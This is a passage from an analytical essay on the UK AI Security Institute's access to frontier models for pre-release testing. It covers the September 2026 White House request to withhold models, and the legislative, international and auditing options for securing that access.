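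Some of the bluntest criticism of the companies has come from Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. He told The Guardian in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to a summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). People often speak more freely after leaving a job, so this is only a weak hint that AISI's current staff hold back. The current directors were also blunt in their November letter to the prime minister, but they wrote about the limits of safety methods in general and did not single out a company.

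Better evidence would come from comparing drafts of AISI's reports from before and after the companies saw them, or from former employees describing what AISI removed and why. An inquiry by MPs could ask for both. Anthropic's redaction of much of the evidence in METR's November report is a precedent for the kind of influence Kahn has in mind, but readers knew about those redactions. If AISI censored itself before a company asked for anything, there might be no trace outside the institute.

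On the current evidence, AISI has a motive to hold back criticism of the companies that give it access to their models, but it has repeatedly published material that an institute afraid of losing that access would have withheld. The claim that AISI avoids criticising the companies at all is wrong, and the broader claim that it holds back is unproven.

### The White House request of September 2026

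Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September. Eight days later, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted the model to AISI but had given similar American organisations access. The report prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

Anthropic had announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic, according to Jones. The response didn't explain why AISI hadn't received the model.

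On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's report and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

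The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said the White House had made the request "because they're American companies", and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

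That reason makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws will find them in American systems too, and the government may want to fix those before more people can use the model. Attacks on American infrastructure are unlikely to come from AISI, but each additional organisation with access adds to the risk that something goes wrong. AISI's July test had just shown this, although the official's reason was unrelated to that test.

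On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision. According to Butcher, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately get a comment from Trump's representatives or from either company.

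Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer, because AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since its launch, 40 days before the Telegraph report. But AISI had suspended its riskiest hacking tests until the end of September, so for much of that period it could not have run them on a new model.

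It is also unclear whether the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted it, while Stan says only that Anthropic "appears to have agreed" to the request. Neither gives the date the White House first approached the companies. If the policy covered every new frontier model, it is odd that AISI could test OpenAI's Astra before its release, within days of Mythos 5.1's launch. American testers may have finished with Astra sooner, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

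AISI eventually got to test some of the models involved, and its October study of the July incident included results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But AISI exists partly to warn people before a release, and results that arrive weeks afterwards are much less useful for that.

### Pressure from Washington

The episode shows that Kahn was right to call AISI's access fragile. It came a month after his column, and AISI had no legal means of resisting. Kahn had not foreseen that the pressure would come from a government, and AISI could not have avoided it by being polite to the companies.

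Signs of this had appeared before he wrote. In June the American government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that essentially banned foreign users from both. By 18 July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The restrictions also help explain why a request was so effective. News reports disagree on whether the White House asked the companies to withhold their models or ordered them to, but the difference may not have mattered much. Anthropic had seen in June what the government could do to its foreign business, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

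Access does not appear to have been restored in exchange for silence about the companies. AISI published its results on Astra on 28 September, four days after the Politico report, which would have been the obvious time to go quiet if it wanted to protect its access. Narayan gave a speech in London the day after The Telegraph reported that access was back. According to Butcher, he planned to warn that the companies must improve their security and "cannot be left to regulate themselves". AISI published its long report on Mythos 5 on 23 October.

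AISI now needs the American government's consent as well as the companies', and it needs British ministers to argue its case in Washington. Ministers might therefore delay a law that the White House dislikes, or AISI might avoid research that makes American policy look bad. There is no public evidence that either has happened. But this risk is more serious than the one Kahn describes, because a company that cuts AISI off has to worry about new British laws, while the American government does not.

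### What a British law could enforce

The most direct remedy would be a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing. It would protect AISI well against the danger Kahn has in mind, because a company unhappy with AISI's last report would still have to submit its next model. AISI could criticise the company without fear of losing the formal right to test.

It would do less about what happened in September. Parliament can pass a law about an American company, but enforcing it requires some hold over that company, such as an office, customers or income in Britain. Britain could fine a company that sells an untested model there, or ban the sale. It would be much harder to force a company to hand over a model it had developed in California and wasn't offering in Britain.

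A copyright case shows how the location of training can matter. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, alleging that the company had copied its pictures to train an image generator. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Getty dropped this part of its claim because it accepted there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain. A testing law based on where a company trains its models would have the same weakness, and would cover far less than one based on where the company sells them.

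Even that would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was supplying only to American organisations. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models would have been easier cases if the companies wanted to sell them in Britain. But if the American government had formally banned sharing those models with AISI, the companies would have had to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. They would probably have delayed the British launch, so British customers would have waited longer and AISI still would not have had the models before their American release.

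Parliament would also have to decide what a company must submit. eWeek points out that a law could cover only the basic model, or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. A law limited to the basic model could miss the dangerous uses, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what its user lets it do, as the July test showed. But including agents might require new tests every time a company gave an agent another tool.

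A compulsory system might also reduce the help that companies now give AISI voluntarily. Companies that had to submit a model might supply only what the law required and stop sharing internal monitors, early copies and informal explanations. Parliament could list these in the law, but it could not easily require a company's engineers to be helpful. If the law made companies hand over the models themselves, AISI would have to store them securely, and Irving's warning about theft would apply to AISI's own computers.

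### Where legislation stands

By early December the government had not proposed a legal duty to submit models. Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. At the Labour conference in September he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

One of his reasons was that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese reported that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this was "overstating the position". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but can lawfully use material it owns or has licensed.

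Narayan's argument would have little bearing on AISI's access even if he were right about the law. AISI mostly needs models that American companies build, and British copyright law does little to stop those companies from training them outside Britain.

Two narrower measures were under discussion that autumn. The Telegraph reported one of them, in which Narayan would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical infrastructure face tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. This would give the government information about AI misuse that doesn't come from the companies that make the models, though it would not give AISI access to any models.

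The other was a private member's bill, meaning one proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. It would make it illegal to build superintelligence in Britain, and ministers would have to keep watch on technologies that might lead to it and limit them. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present it on 8 September, according to Jones. Such bills seldom become law without government support, and Narayan's comments at the conference later that month suggest this one is unlikely to get it.

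### International standards

Burnham has put more effort into international agreement. He pledged at the United Nations in September to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, and told his party's conference that he wanted a "new global code" for AI. The Straits Times reported that by 30 November he was seeking a deal among the G20 countries that year.

A common standard that included the United States would spare American companies conflicting demands from two governments, which a British law can't do. But it would need Trump's agreement. He has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although The Straits Times saw signs of a shift after his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A deal that everyone can sign may also leave out compulsory testing, which AISI needs most.

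AISI can help write such standards but can't enforce them. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI published technical guidance in October on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. Such guidance is quick to produce and update, but companies can legally ignore it.

### An industry body and paid auditors

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry body, which Kahn has doubts about. It could require every member to submit its models, and might get more technical detail than companies would give a government. But if the companies paid for it and chose its leaders, it would depend on them more than AISI does. Companies can withhold models from AISI, but they can't cut its budget, which comes from the British government.

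Outside auditors would have a similar problem if the companies chose and paid them, which is likely under self-regulation. Butcher describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, as self-regulation.

Companies in other industries also choose and pay their financial auditors, and the system works tolerably well because the law sets the auditors' duties and punishes those who neglect them. Self-regulation has no such law behind it. An AI auditor who upset a client could lose the contract, which is more direct pressure than the kind Kahn attributes to AISI. Auditors might still see things that AISI doesn't, such as whether a company made the fix it described in a system card. How much this would help the public depends on whether auditors are allowed to publish what they find.

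### Work that needs no permission

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on testing models before release and support Britain's assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for paying customers. AISI could develop its free testing software, Inspect, into a common standard and help set the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which approves testing and certification bodies, could then certify the firms that meet those requirements.

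They also want AISI to do more research on problems that no single company will solve, such as how to identify and trace an AI agent's actions. The maintainer of myNetwork would have found that useful in July. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers.

Narayan has similarly argued that testing alone is not enough and that countries must build up their defences, according to *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026). A hospital with well-protected computers is safer from AI-assisted hacking whether or not AISI had early access to the model.

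A broader role would make AISI harder to threaten. If more of its work used downloadable models, its own software and reports from attack victims, losing access to a company's next model would do less damage, and AISI would have less reason to worry about annoying anyone. The main drawback is the demand on staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and engineers can't test the next Mythos during the hours they spend writing standards for assurance firms. Helping to build an industry would also require a political decision to widen AISI's mandate.

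None of this work could fully replace early access. Downloadable models are still months behind the best closed ones, and reports from victims come after the damage is done. To get advance warning about the most capable models, AISI needs the companies to share them, and since September it has also needed the US government not to object.
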